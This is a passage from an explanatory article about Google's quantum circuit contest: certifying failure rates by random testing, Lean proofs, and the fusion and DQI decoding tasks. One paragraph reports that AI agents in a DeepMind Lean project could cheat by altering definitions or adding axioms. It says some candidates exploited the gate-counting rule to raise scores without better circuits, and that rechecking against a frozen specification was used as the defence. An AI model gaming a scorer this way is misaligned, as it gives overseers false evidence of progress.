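That confidence level is much stricter than the 95 percent common in science, which would give a limit of about 3/N, roughly thirty times lower. Cryptographers use levels like 2⁻¹²⁸ because an attacker can try an enormous number of files in private. Babbush and colleagues needed that protection because their tests had no secret salt. In Google's competition the salt already prevents private attempts, so the strict level mostly makes the certified limit pessimistic. Even a perfect decoder is scored as if it might fail almost 0.09 percent of the time.

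The same reasoning works if some runs fail. The checker calculates the failure rate at which that many failures or fewer would have a probability of only 2⁻¹²⁸. This is called a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. With 10 failures in 102,400 runs, an observed rate of about 0.01 percent, the certified limit rises from 0.087 percent to about 0.12 percent.

### From single inputs to superpositions

These tests use one basis state at a time, but the algorithm runs the circuit on a superposition, Σ αₓ|x⟩. We need to know how far the final state can be from the intended one if the circuit fails on a few basis states.

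Khattar and colleagues first fix one set of measurement results, r. With r fixed, the circuit maps each basis state to a single basis state with some phase, and it agrees with the intended operation, U, on the inputs that pass. The actual and intended output states therefore differ only in the part that comes from failing inputs.

Let εᵣ be the total probability, Σ|αₓ|², of the inputs that fail for this r. The part of the state on those inputs is then a vector of length √εᵣ. The circuit turns it into a wrong vector of the same length as the correct one. The two vectors are at most 2√εᵣ apart, which happens when they point in opposite directions because the circuit gets the sign wrong.

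The next step is to average over the possible sets of measurement results, which are all equally likely. The average of εᵣ is the failure rate ε, so the squared distance between the actual and intended states is at most 4ε. (Strictly, this compares states that include a record of the measurement results, but discarding the record can't make them easier to tell apart.) Two unit vectors this close have an overlap of at least 1 − 2ε, and so the trace distance between the states is at most

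√(1 − (1 − 2ε)²) ≤ 2√ε.

The trace distance between two states is the most that replacing one with the other can change the probability of any measurement result, whatever the algorithm does next. If a perfect circuit would lead to a good answer half the time and the trace distance is 0.06, the actual circuit leads to one at least 44 percent of the time.

| Runs with no failures | Failure rate below | Trace distance at most |
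|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 0.87% | 0.19 |
| 102,400 | 0.087% | 0.059 |
| 1,024,000 | 0.0087% | 0.019 |

A failure rate under 1 percent can change a result by 19 percentage points, and this bound is nearly tight. If a circuit gets everything right except the sign on inputs that carry 1 percent of the probability, the trace distance is 0.199, almost exactly 2√0.01. Most measurements will show a smaller effect. For example, a measurement that tests for the intended state would still find it 96 percent of the time.

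Because of the square root, the guarantee for superpositions improves slowly. Running ten times as many tests reduces the certified failure rate to a tenth, but the trace distance only to about a third. Certifying a trace distance of 0.01 would take about 3.5 million runs without a failure. At the speed Khattar and colleagues report for decoders, those runs would take about an hour and a half on one processor core, which is feasible for a final check but slow for an agent trying thousands of variants.

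### What the argument assumes

The failure rate in this argument gives each input the weight |αₓ|² that it has in the algorithm. The test inputs must therefore follow the same distribution, which can be calculated exactly for this problem, and Google's checker draws from it. Drawing uniformly from all the allowed error patterns would be a poor test. The decoder has to handle up to 35 errors, and there are so many more patterns with 35 errors than with 34 that only about 1 in 475,000 uniform draws would have fewer than 35. In the algorithm, patterns with exactly 35 errors have only about 2.8 percent of the probability, so a uniform sample would barely test the patterns that make up the other 97 percent.

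For the fusion task, nobody could do that in advance, because the distribution depends on where the electrons are, which is part of what the simulation has to compute. Testing every input avoids the problem, because if no input fails, ε is zero whatever the distribution. Small phase errors within the tolerance remain, but Khattar and colleagues calculate that these errors have a negligible effect on the bound.

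The derivation also assumes that, for a fixed set of measurement results, the circuit sends different inputs to different outputs. If several failing inputs ended up in the same basis state, their amplitudes could add, and the wrong part of the state could be longer than √εᵣ. Passing inputs can't share an output because the intended operation is reversible. The assumption therefore concerns the failing inputs, which a random sample may not include, and none of the three checks tests it directly.

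Khattar and colleagues note that the assumption holds if every qubit the circuit measures or resets is a function of the other qubits. A circuit that keeps x intact in its own register and measures only scratch qubits automatically meets this condition, because the scratch values depend on x even when they are wrong. The reference decoder overwrites its input partway through and restores it at the end, so anyone who adds approximations to a circuit like this has to make sure the condition still holds.

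Another assumption is that entrants can't choose their tests. Even with the salt, they could submit many versions of a file and hope that one gets favorable tests, but they would gain little. A decoder with a failure rate of 0.01 percent would fail about 10 of its 102,400 tests on average. It would pass them all about once in 28,000 submissions, and doing so would only lower its certified limit from about 0.12 percent to 0.087 percent. Entrants have to trust Google to keep the salt secret and run the tests honestly, at least until it publishes the salt.

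Finally, rare failures have to be tolerable, and whether they are depends on what the circuit is for. In the optimization task, an ordinary computer can check how good each solution is. If the decoder fails, the user may have to run the algorithm again but won't accept a bad solution by mistake. Citing earlier analyses, Babbush and colleagues claim that if 1 percent of the values in the superposition are wrong, Shor's algorithm fails at most 1 percent of the time. The general bound would allow 20 percentage points because it has to cover every algorithm.

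Repeated use makes failures much less tolerable. The decoder runs once per attempt, but a fusion simulation with 218 electrons calculates 1/√x for 23,653 pairs of electrons in each time step. In the worst case the errors add up, so even with a failure rate of one in a billion, the bound on the trace distance would be about 0.00006 for each use and more than 1 for the whole step. A bound above 1 guarantees nothing, because a trace distance can't exceed 1. A random sample of any practical size would be useless here, so it makes sense that this task allows no failures and tests every input.

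### Proofs instead of tests

Random sampling can also check some circuits slightly beyond the kickmix class. Demarie and colleagues showed in 2016 how an ordinary computer can check a circuit with two layers of Fourier transforms. Someone has to supply the expected result, which must be reasonably likely. The computer then estimates that result's amplitude by following a random sample of the paths through the circuit. This confirms only one result for one input and doesn't show that a subroutine works on all its inputs.

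A proof can cover all of them. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people or AI agents write theorems and proofs, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. Because the kernel checks the algebra without simulating any basis states, the memory needed to store a quantum state doesn't limit the proof, and the circuit can create superpositions freely. A single theorem can also cover a construction for every problem size, whereas Google's tests cover only one.

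In the DeepMind project that Shirobokov and colleagues describe, researchers began each problem by writing a specification in Lean. It defined what the circuit had to do and how to count its cost, and left blanks for AI agents to fill in with the circuit, the claimed cost and the proofs. Because an agent could cheat by changing a definition, weakening the theorem or adding a convenient axiom, a separate program rechecked every submission in a clean environment. It accepted a submission only if the theorems and definitions matched a frozen copy of the specification, the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, and the cost matched the claimed value.

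Even so, some candidates exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates to improve their scores without improving the circuit, and the researchers had to revise the specification. Lean can guarantee that a circuit meets its specification but not that the specification is right. *QEDIA* (2026), a paper about proving quantum programs correct in Lean, states explicitly that the kernel checks the proofs and the authors are responsible for the specifications. Google's tests also depend on human judgment, since someone had to choose the target phases, the input distribution and the rules for counting gates.

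Proofs also take a lot of work to maintain. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) gives the example of tzap, an open-source circuit optimizer. Its core methods have a Lean version with proofs of correctness, but developers are adding newer methods faster than they can extend the formal model. One remedy would be for an optimizer to produce, with each circuit, a certificate that a simpler program could check, so that users wouldn't have to trust the optimizer.

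A public contest can already require proofs. *Formally verified harness for Shor's order finding algorithm with O(n²⁺ᵋ) gate cost* (Suresh, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) presents an open challenge called ForShor, about circuits for factoring large numbers. Entrants submit rules for breaking a large multiplication into smaller ones, rather than a circuit. The rules specify how many pieces to use at each size and which additions and shifts to perform on them. Karatsuba's method is the simplest case.

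Each ForShor entry needs a Lean proof that its rules meet certain conditions, such as that no shift discards a nonzero bit and that every register returns to its initial value. Existing proofs by Suresh and colleagues then establish that the whole circuit works and set an upper limit on how fast its gate count grows with the length of the number. The disadvantage is that entrants have much less freedom. They can only change how the multiplication is split up, whereas entrants in Google's competition can replace the entire decoding method.

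Fuzz testing also has an advantage when a circuit is deliberately approximate, because the checker only has to count failures. A proof would have to establish which inputs a shortcut affects and how likely they are, which could easily be harder than inventing the shortcut.

Khattar and colleagues nevertheless suggest that entries could include proofs as AI models and proof assistants improve. An entrant would submit a program that generates the circuit for any problem size, together with a proof of its correctness and resource use. Agents could then work on complete quantum algorithms, including the parts that a kickmix simulator can't run. Agents did write such proofs in the DeepMind paper, which appeared less than four weeks after the competition paper and shares five of its six authors. Shirobokov and colleagues still found it effective to search with fast numerical tests and add formal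 proofs afterward when an ordinary computer can simulate the circuits.

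## The fusion task: inverse square roots for simulating fusion fuel

In inertial confinement fusion, a powerful laser or similar machine squeezes a pellet of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse. Each reaction between deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) with 3.5 million electronvolts of energy. The fuel ignites only if the alpha particles heat it faster than it loses energy. Whether they do depends on the fuel's stopping power, the rate at which a material absorbs the kinetic energy of a charged particle moving through it.

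The fusion task comes from a proposal to calculate stopping power on a quantum computer. The calculation must repeatedly account for the repulsion between every pair of electrons, which requires the inverse of the distance between them.

### Why stopping power is hard to find

The fuel passes through a state called warm dense matter on its way to ignition, where strong electrical forces, heat and quantum effects are all important. Only specialized facilities can create this state, and their samples are uneven and short-lived, so measurements are scarce. *Experimental discrimination of ion stopping models near the Bragg peak* reports measurements of ions near the speed at which a plasma slows them most strongly. The results ruled out several standard models of this slowing. *Proton stopping measurements at low velocity in warm dense carbon* reports that the energy slow protons lost differed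 significantly from the predictions of classical models and agreed best with simulations based on time-dependent density functional theory.

These simulations treat each electron as moving in an average field that the others create. This saves a lot of computing, but nobody has a reliable way to measure the resulting error or reduce it step by step. The simulations are still slow. Sandia, a US national laboratory that works on nuclear weapons and fusion, says stopping-power calculations use tens to hundreds of millions of processor-hours a year on some of the government's largest supercomputers.

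Physicists from Google, Sandia and other institutions worked out how a quantum computer could follow the electrons without the averaging. *Quantum computation of stopping power for inertial fusion target design* (Rubin, Berry and colleagues, 2023), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, describes the method. One example is an alpha particle crossing hydrogen with 218 electrons. The computer would simulate the crossing up to a chosen moment and then measure the alpha particle's kinetic energy. Repeating this 50 times for each of ten moments would show how fast the energy falls, which gives the stopping power.

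### From repulsion to an inverse square root

A quantum state changes phase at a rate proportional to its energy. Two electrons a distance r apart have a repulsion energy proportional to 1/r. Over a short time δ, the repulsion therefore shifts the phase by an amount proportional to δ/r.

The electrons also have kinetic energy, which depends on their momenta instead of their positions. Rubin and colleagues' method divides time into short steps and alternates between the two kinds of energy. In each step, it applies the phases for repulsion while the registers hold positions, uses a quantum Fourier transform to switch to momenta, applies the phases for kinetic energy, and switches back. The repulsion part can be a kickmix circuit because each basis state gives every electron a definite position, so ordinary arithmetic can compute the phase.

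The positions lie on a grid. If two electrons are a, b and c grid steps apart in the three directions, the circuit first computes

x = a² + b² + c².

The distance is √x, so the phase must be proportional to 1/√x. In the contest's version, each coordinate has ten bits, one for the sign and nine for the size, so it runs from −511 to 511. Two coordinates differ by at most 1,022, so x is at most 3 × 1,022² = 3,133,452, which fits in 22 bits. Computing x takes only 289 Toffoli gates by the formula that Khattar and colleagues cite. They leave this step out of the task, so entrants start from x.

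The smallest input is 1, because Khattar and colleagues assume that two electrons never occupy the same grid point. But the Pauli exclusion principle only prevents electrons with the same spin from sharing a point, and Shirobokov and colleagues note that two electrons with opposite spins can do so. A full simulation would need a separate rule for x = 0, where 1/√x is infinite, but the contest doesn't test that input.

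Rubin and colleagues estimated 2,395 Toffolis per pair of electrons on a coarser grid with six-bit coordinates, so applying the repulsion once to all 23,653 pairs takes about 57 million. They chose a formula that keeps the error small with fairly long time steps but applies the repulsion 17 times in each step, which takes nearly a billion Toffolis. The kinetic part takes far fewer, since it only involves adding up 218 squared momenta. They estimated that all 500 runs would take 1.4 × 10¹⁵ Toffolis and 6,170 logical qubits. The number of time steps is uncertain because they extrapolated it from numerical tests with two to four particles, and they expect the true requirement to be lower.

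They also analyzed a second method of simulating the fuel, in which most of the gates move electron data in and out of working registers. The DeepMind agents later cut the resources for the whole simulation 11.8-fold by reworking this second method. Computing 1/√x therefore dominates the step-by-step method, but not every method of simulating fusion fuel.

The same routine is useful outside fusion. *Nanostructure modelling with early fault tolerant quantum computers* (2026) describes a simulation of particles in two dimensions that also computes the squared distance x between every pair of particles, then applies a phase proportional to 1/√x.

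### Following x = 17 through the baseline

If two electrons are 3, 2 and 2 grid steps apart along the three axes, then x = 9 + 4 + 4 = 17, and the circuit has to shift the phase by 1/√17 ≈ 0.2425356 of a full turn. The table shows what each stage of Google's reference circuit computes for this example, in exact arithmetic, and how many Toffolis the stage uses.

| Stage | Result for x = 17 | Toffoli gates |
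|---|---|---|
| Shift out leading zeros | 1.0625, after 8 shifts | 120 |
| Look up polynomial coefficients | The set for 1 to 1.5 | 3 |
| Evaluate the cubic polynomial | 0.9701981 | 1,071 |
| Refine with one Newton-Raphson step | 0.9701425 | 2,380 |
| Shift back | 0.2425356 | 300 |
| Apply the phase | 0.2425356 turns | 0, plus rotations |
| Undo the calculation | x = 17, scratch qubits at 0 | 3,861 |

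**Shifting.** The inputs range from 1 to more than three million, and 1/√x ranges from 1 to about 0.0006. A circuit that handled them all on one fixed scale would need 35 binary places to get 24 significant bits for the largest inputs, and its multipliers would spend much of their effort on zeros. The baseline therefore first brings every input into the range from 1 to 4. It looks at the top two bits of the register and, if both are 0, shifts everything left by two places. It does this up to ten times. In 22 bits, 17 is

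00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 01 00 01,

so eight pairs of zeros go. The circuit treats the new leading pair as the whole-number part, which makes the result 01.0001 in binary, or 1.0625.

The circuit shifts the number two places at a time because each such shift to the left multiplies it by 4, which exactly halves its inverse square root. The circuit can then correct for the shifts at the end by moving the answer one place for each shift. To do this, it needs a record of how many shifts it made. The inputs 17 and 68, for example, both become 1.0625, but 17 takes eight shifts and 68 takes seven. Ten scratch qubits record the shifts, one qubit for each.

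The quantum circuit performs the shift by rotating the bits. The zeros at the top, which an ordinary processor would discard, wrap around to the bottom, where the shift needs zeros.

**Estimating.** Next the circuit estimates the inverse square root of the shifted number with a cubic polynomial. For numbers from 1 to 1.5, with t standing for the number minus 1, the polynomial is approximately

0.999941 − 0.496099t + 0.332611t² − 0.148768t³.

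At t = 0.0625 this gives 0.9701981. The correct value is 0.9701425, so the estimate is too high by about 6 parts in 100,000.

A second polynomial covers 1.5 to 2, and rescaled versions of the two cover 2 to 4. The top three bits of the shifted number select one of four sets of coefficients, which a small table lookup (a QROM) loads. The circuit evaluates the polynomial from the inside out, as a₀ − t(a₁ − t(a₂ − a₃t)), which needs only three multiplications. Finding t takes little work, because subtracting 1 from a number such as 01.0001 just means clearing a bit.

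**Refining.** Newton-Raphson iteration is a standard way to improve an approximate solution of an equation. For the inverse square root of a number w, it turns an estimate y₀ into

y₁ = ½ y₀(3 − w y₀²).

This formula avoids division, which is slow in a quantum circuit. If y₀ were exactly right, w y₀² would be 1, the bracket would be 2, and the estimate would stay the same. If y₀ is off by a small fraction e, then y₁ is too low by a fraction of about 1.5e². In the example, w y₀² is 1.0001146 and the new estimate is 0.970142495. Its relative error is about 5 in a billion, so one step has reduced the error by a factor of more than ten thousand.

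The refinement roughly doubles the number of correct bits, so the circuit can evaluate the polynomial with about 17 binary places and use 28 or more only afterward. Instead of multiplying by ½, it treats each bit of the result as worth half as much.

Programmers know this combination of a quick guess and one Newton-Raphson step from the video game Quake III Arena, whose source code became public in 2005. The game's guess relied on how computers store floating-point numbers. Its final answers were off by up to 0.175 percent, which is fine for graphics but about 30,000 times the error the contest allows. The quantum circuit stores numbers in fixed-point form, so it uses the polynomial for its guess.

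An earlier quantum proposal used five Newton-Raphson steps from a single starting value. Rubin and colleagues tested it and found that it reached its claimed precision only if the inputs varied by less than a factor of five. They also found that their own method, which combined a cubic with one Newton-Raphson step, was almost as precise and worked over the full range.

**Applying the phase.** The circuit shifts the answer back to its true size, which for x = 17 means dividing by 4 to get 0.2425356. It then applies a phase rotation for each of the result's 40 bits that is 1. The first bit controls a rotation of half a turn, the next a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. In binary the answer begins 0.0011111, so the circuit adds an eighth of a turn, a sixteenth, a thirty-second and so on, for a total of about 0.2425 turns.

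Several registers still hold intermediate results, so the circuit runs its stages in reverse to clear them. The reverse pass uses only 13 fewer Toffolis than the forward pass. That difference matches the ten ANDs that record shifts and the three used for the lookup, since measurement can erase an AND without a Toffoli.

Rubin and colleagues had proposed avoiding this second half by keeping about 2,000 qubits from the forward calculation, which would let the circuit undo the arithmetic without any Toffolis. The contest's score multiplies qubits by gates, so keeping that many qubits is unattractive. With 2,000 qubits and 2,395 Toffolis, their design would score about 4.8 million even on the coarser grid, more than twice the baseline's score on the finer one.

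### The test

An entry is a single circuit file. The circuit has one named register of 22 qubits, which holds x, and any number of scratch qubits. For every x from 1 to 3,133,452, it must shift the phase by 1/√x of a turn and leave everything else as it was. In a real simulation, the shift would be 1/√x times a constant that depends on the length of the time step. The contest sets this constant to 1. Rubin and colleagues point out that building the constant into the polynomial and the Newton-Raphson step adds no Toffolis.

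The phase may be off by at most 2⁻²⁴ of its correct value, or about 6 parts in 100 million. Rubin and colleagues chose this precision to keep the error of the whole simulation acceptable. Because the tolerance is relative, the absolute limit is much tighter for electrons that are far apart. It is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ of a turn for x = 17 and 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹ of a turn for the largest x.

The full test runs the circuit 64 times on each input, for a total of 200,540,928 runs, and a single failure disqualifies the circuit. The checker tests every input, so the secret salt only affects the random measurement results in each run. The baseline's largest relative error, at x = 2,588,411, is 2.84 × 10⁻⁸, a little under half of what the rules allow.

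### The score

The score is Q × C, and lower is better. Q is the total number of qubits, including the 22 that hold x. C is the average number of Toffolis per run plus a quarter of the number of T gates. The count is averaged because some gates run only after certain measurement results.

The phase rotations need a rule of their own. The simulator applies each one exactly, but an error-corrected machine can't do that for most angles and has to approximate them with a sequence of T gates and Clifford gates. In the baseline, the rotations by half a turn and a quarter turn are Clifford gates and add nothing to the score. The rotation by an eighth of a turn is a single T gate. The other 37 are finer, and the scoring formula charges each of them

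0.56 log₂(1/ε) + 5.3 T gates,

where ε is the error allowed in that rotation. To set ε, the checker finds the input at which the circuit's phase comes closest to breaking the tolerance, takes the margin that remains there, and divides it evenly among the fine rotations (with a factor of π to convert the units). A circuit whose arithmetic uses up most of the tolerance leaves less for the rotations, so it pays more for them. The charge grows slowly, though. With 37 rotations, halving the margin adds only about five Toffolis to C.

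For the baseline, the formula gives about 27 T gates per fine rotation. The fine rotations and the single T gate together add 253 to the 7,735 Toffolis, so C is 7,988. The circuit uses 260 qubits, so its score is 260 × 7,988, or about 2.08 million. From there, removing one qubit improves the score about as much as removing 31 Toffolis.

### What Google leaves open

Khattar and colleagues call the baseline "merely a starting point". The reference circuit fully implements a calculation that Rubin and colleagues had sketched only in enough detail to estimate its gate count.

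Google's researchers name a few possible changes but don't say which would work best. A simpler polynomial over a wider range might take fewer gates than a cubic over a narrow one. An entrant could also further tune the precision of the coefficients in the lookup table, or replace the whole scheme with one good polynomial for all the inputs.

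## The optimization task: decoding errors for a quantum algorithm

The second task comes from optimization, the search for a candidate that satisfies as many requirements as possible. Researchers have asked for decades whether quantum computers can beat ordinary ones at this, and the question is still largely open, according to Google Research's *A new quantum toolkit for optimization*. *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (Jordan, Shutty and colleagues, 2024), also published in *Nature*, proposed a new approach called decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), which turns an optimization problem into a problem of correcting errors. Entrants have to redesign the circuit that corrects those errors.

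### Fitting a polynomial to allowed values

The optimization problem in this task is optimal polynomial intersection (OPI). Each of many points has a set of allowed values, and the goal is to find a polynomial of limited degree that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible.

A small example uses the numbers 0 to 6 with arithmetic modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The polynomial has to be a straight line, a + by, and there are six points. The table shows the results for the line 2y.

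| Point y | Allowed values | Value of 2y | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 5 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 1, 4, 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 0, 3, 6 | 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 1, 2, 5 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 0, 3, 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 2, 3, 6 | 5 | No |

This line satisfies five of the six points. Trying each of the 49 lines shows that none satisfies all six. A random line satisfies about 2.6 points on average.

The contest's version has 4,095 points and a polynomial with 70 coefficients, each from the 4,096-element field described earlier. Each point has 2,016 allowed values out of 4,096. There are 2⁸⁴⁰ candidate polynomials, far too many to try, but an ordinary computer can check any one of them almost instantly by evaluating it at every point and counting how many of the values are allowed.

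OPI is attractive for demonstrating quantum advantage because its solutions are easy to check. Quantum advantage means solving a problem on a quantum computer that no ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. In several earlier demonstrations, a quantum processor produced random samples, and the time an ordinary computer needs to check such samples grows exponentially with the size of the processor. With OPI, anyone could confirm the result without trusting the quantum computer.

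The best fast classical method known for this problem is Prange's algorithm, from 1962. It picks allowed values at as many points as the polynomial has coefficients, then finds the polynomial that passes through them. At the other points, the polynomial takes allowed values only by chance. In the small example, picking 2 at point 1 and 4 at point 2 gives the line 2y. In the contest's version, the polynomial is guaranteed to take allowed values at 70 points and does so at about half of the other 4,025, for an average total of about 2,051.

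*Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025) reports that DQI would average about 2,360. The gap is much wider when the polynomial has more coefficients. With one coefficient for every ten points and half of all values allowed, Jordan and colleagues calculate that DQI satisfies about 72 percent of the points and Prange's algorithm 55 percent.

### Turning optimization into error correction

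DQI tries to prepare the state

Σ P(f(x)) |x⟩.

Here x is the list of a candidate's coefficients, f(x) is the number of points the candidate satisfies, and P is a polynomial that makes good candidates more likely to be measured. Measuring the state returns x with probability proportional to |P(f(x))|². If P squared its input, a line that satisfies five points would be 39 times as likely to come up as a line that satisfies two.

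There are 2⁸⁴⁰ amplitudes, too many to set one by one, so DQI builds the state's Fourier transform, which describes them as a sum of waves. Whether a candidate satisfies the rule at a given point depends only on its value there, so a small set of waves describes that rule. The function f adds up the rules for all the points. If P has degree ℓ, each term of P(f) multiplies at most ℓ rules together, so each resulting wave involves at most ℓ points.

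A list of 4,095 field elements, with at most ℓ of them nonzero, can therefore label each wave. Coding theorists call such a list an error pattern, because it can describe which symbols of a message changed in transmission and by how much. These errors have nothing to do with faults in the quantum computer. The algorithm creates them on purpose, in these steps:

1. Prepare a superposition of error patterns, with amplitudes that depend on P.
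2. Compute 70 field elements from each pattern, called its syndrome. They give the frequency of the corresponding wave.
3. Erase the pattern and keep the syndrome.
4. Apply a quantum Fourier transform, which turns each frequency into its wave. The waves add up to P(f(x)).
5. Measure x.

The third step is difficult. If the circuit left the error patterns in memory, they would stop the waves from interfering, just as a dirty scratch qubit does. To erase a pattern reversibly, the circuit has to compute it from the syndrome, which is what an error-correcting decoder does. For OPI, the code is a Reed-Solomon code, for which efficient decoders have existed for decades.

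A decoder that can correct more errors lets P have a higher degree, which makes good candidates more likely. Jordan and colleagues proved that, for large problems, the expected fraction of satisfied points is

(√(λ(1 − ρ)) + √((1 − λ)ρ))²,

where λ is the number of correctable errors divided by the number of points and ρ is the fraction of values allowed at each point. If the decoder can't correct any errors, λ is 0 and the formula gives ρ, the same as guessing. Correcting 35 errors in the contest's version raises the result from 49.2 to 58.4 percent, or about 2,393 points. The actual average of 2,360 is slightly lower because the formula is exact only in the limit of large problems.

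### Whether the advantage will last

No one has proved that ordinary computers can't solve OPI quickly. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) lists it among the problems where a rigorous quantum algorithm beats the best known classical methods, and calls the difficulty of improving on Prange's algorithm an open question.

Two results give reason for caution. Cryptographers proposed a version of OPI as a hard problem in 1999, and others soon broke it with a lattice attack, as *On Worst-Case Optimal Polynomial Intersection* (2026) recounts. For another problem, Jordan and colleagues constructed a large set of random equations on which DQI did better than the general-purpose classical methods they tried, but they then wrote a specialized classical program that did slightly better than DQI in a seven-minute run.

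The strongest attack that Khattar, Shutty and colleagues describe on the contest's version of OPI extends Prange's algorithm. Each field element has 12 bits, so fixing the polynomial's value at 70 points takes 840 linear equations on bits. The extended attack spreads these equations over more points, restricting the value at each point to a subset that contains an unusually high share of allowed values. To weaken the attack, the researchers chose allowed sets that overlap as little as possible with such subsets. The attack still reduces the expected number of attempts needed to reach 2,393 points from about 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²³.

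They consider that enough to make the problem infeasible, but the margin is small. They estimate that the Frontier supercomputer could make 2.4 × 10²¹ attempts a day with Prange's algorithm. If attempts with the extended version are as fast, Frontier would need about 80 days. A polynomial with 90 coefficients would be much safer, because the attack would then take about 2 × 10²⁸ attempts, or some 25,000 years on the same machine.

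Other attacks try to use the fact that the answer is a low-degree polynomial. The standard interpolation methods work only if the fraction of satisfied points exceeds about √(rn/m), where r is the number of allowed values at each point, n the number of coefficients and m the number of points. For the contest's numbers this threshold is 5.9, so these methods can't work, because a fraction can't exceed 1. *Quantum Advantage via Solving Multivariate Polynomials* (2025) reports unsuccessful attempts to exploit the structure of Reed-Solomon codes in a classical attack on a related problem.

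The main classical challenge since then is *Approximate sampling from decoded quantum interferometry via Markov chain Monte Carlo methods* (July 2026). An ordinary computer can efficiently calculate the probability of any single DQI output, and the paper's method uses these probabilities to guide a random walk toward good candidates. The walk reliably matched DQI's results across a broad range of problem sizes. On OPI, its running time grew roughly as 1.1ⁿ, doubling each time n increased by about seven. This growth is exponential, so the result doesn't refute the claimed advantage, but it is slow enough that a convincing demonstration of the advantage may need a larger problem than people had assumed.

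In the other direction, *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* (Kramer, Gil-Fuster and colleagues, 2026) proves that DQI beats every efficient classical algorithm on a variant called folded OPI. In one example, DQI satisfies about 86 percent of the constraints, while any classical algorithm needs more than a polynomial number of queries to get noticeably above 65 percent. The proof assumes that an algorithm can get information about the allowed sets only by checking whether particular values belong to them. It doesn't cover the contest's version, where the sets follow a published formula that a classical algorithm might be able to exploit.

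DQI is also no longer the best quantum method for OPI. The algorithm in *Worst-Case Quantum Algorithm for Optimal Polynomial Intersection Beyond Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2026) gets better results using a list decoder, which can return several possible error patterns when there are too many errors for a unique answer. A future demonstration might therefore need a different decoder from the one in this contest.

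OPI also has limited practical value so far. Khattar, Shutty and colleagues call it "essentially a contrived problem". It is appealing because the demonstration would need relatively few gates. They expect to need about 17 runs to find a polynomial that satisfies 2,393 points, using roughly 97 million Toffolis in total. Factoring a 1,024-bit number would take about 1.1 billion Toffolis, though on fewer than half as many logical qubits. They estimate that the demonstration would take about six hours on a machine with 800,000 physical qubits.

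### What the decoder has to do

In the small example, a syndrome has two numbers. The first is the sum of the error values, and the second is the sum of each error value times its point. If the only error is a 4 at point 3, the first number is 4 and the second is 12, which is 5 modulo 7. A decoder designed for at most one error can divide the second number by the first. Modulo 7, 5 divided by 4 is 3, because 4 × 3 leaves remainder 5. The error is therefore at point 3, and its value is the first number, 4.

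Two errors have two unknown positions and two unknown values, too many to recover from two numbers. The contest's syndromes have 70 numbers, enough to recover 35 positions and 35 values. Different patterns of up to 35 errors always have different syndromes, so the answer is unique.

In the original design for DQI, the quantum computer held the whole error pattern in memory until the decoder erased it. Holding 4,095 field elements of 12 bits each would take 49,140 qubits. Khattar, Shutty and colleagues avoid this by creating one element at a time in the same 12 qubits, adding its contribution to the syndrome, and then clearing the qubits with measurement-based uncomputation.

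The pattern is then gone before decoding begins, but each measurement may have changed the sign of some terms in the superposition. The 49,140 measurement results are stored as a record, c, of ordinary bits. If the number of places where both c and a term's error pattern, written in binary, have a 1 is odd, the term's sign is wrong and the circuit has to flip it. Checking this requires the pattern again, or at least its overlap with c.

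An entry therefore receives a syndrome, s, in 840 qubits and the record, c, in ordinary bits. It has to carry out

|s⟩|0…0⟩ → (−1)^{c·e(s)} |s⟩|0…0⟩,

where e(s) is the error pattern with syndrome s, written in binary, and c·e(s) counts the places where both have a 1. Nothing about the errors may remain in the scratch qubits. The circuit doesn't have to handle every possible input. Only about one 840-bit string in 10⁴⁰ is the syndrome of 35 or fewer errors, and the circuit can do anything it likes with the rest.

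### How the baseline decodes

Google's reference circuit first constructs two polynomials from the syndrome. The error locator, σ, equals zero at inputs that correspond to the error positions. The error evaluator, Ω, helps determine the errors' values.

**Extended Euclidean algorithm.** Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by dividing repeatedly and keeping the remainders. The extended version also tracks the multipliers that produce each remainder from the starting numbers. It also works for polynomials. The baseline applies it to z⁷⁰ and the syndrome polynomial, whose coefficients are the syndrome, and stops when the remainder has degree below 35. That remainder is Ω, and the multiplier of the syndrome polynomial is σ.

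The time an ordinary program spends on each division depends on the numbers. A quantum circuit has to run one fixed list of gates on a superposition of inputs that may need different divisions at the same moment. The baseline therefore uses 222 identical rounds, with five small registers that track how far each input has got. The remainders shrink as the multipliers grow, so the baseline saves qubits by storing both in shared registers. These registers take up 1,752 of the circuit's 1,893 qubits, including the 840 that originally held the syndrome.

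**Chien search.** The circuit evaluates σ for each of the 4,095 positions in turn, and a zero means an error at that position. This step multiplies only by fixed constants, which takes CNOT gates and no Toffolis.

Forney's formula gives the value of an error as Ω divided by the derivative of σ (up to sign, which makes no difference in this field). The circuit computes the inverse needed for this division at every position, because the errors are in different places in different parts of the superposition. Each inversion takes 351 Toffolis, and together they take about 1.44 million, a quarter of the total. After recovering an error value, the circuit applies Z gates to the bits that the record selects, clears the value and goes on to the next position.

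Finally, the circuit cleans up by running the Euclidean algorithm backwards. This restores the syndrome and returns all the scratch qubits to 0, leaving only the sign.

The whole baseline circuit uses 5,725,461 Toffolis, about half a million more than the 2025 version, because of the larger multiplier described earlier. In their 2025 paper, Khattar, Shutty and colleagues count 58,215 multiplications in the full DQI circuit. Twelve extra Toffolis in each would add about 700,000, more than enough to explain the gap. The latest revision of that paper gives a similar total, 5.72 million Toffolis, but for the entire DQI algorithm, including the steps that create the errors.

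The same paper explains why the baseline writes out σ in full. An alternative method stores only a compact record of the divisions, called a dialog, and replays it whenever σ is needed. This cuts the number of multiplications in the Euclidean algorithm to about a third. But each replay multiplies quantum values by one another, which takes Toffolis, and a decoder searching 4,095 positions would need more than half a million such multiplications. The dialog method works much better for attacks on elliptic-curve signatures, where many of the best circuits on ecdsa.fail use it.

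Khattar and colleagues say that every part of the baseline can be improved, including how it stores remainders, its arithmetic and the inversion at each position.

### How the score charges for failures

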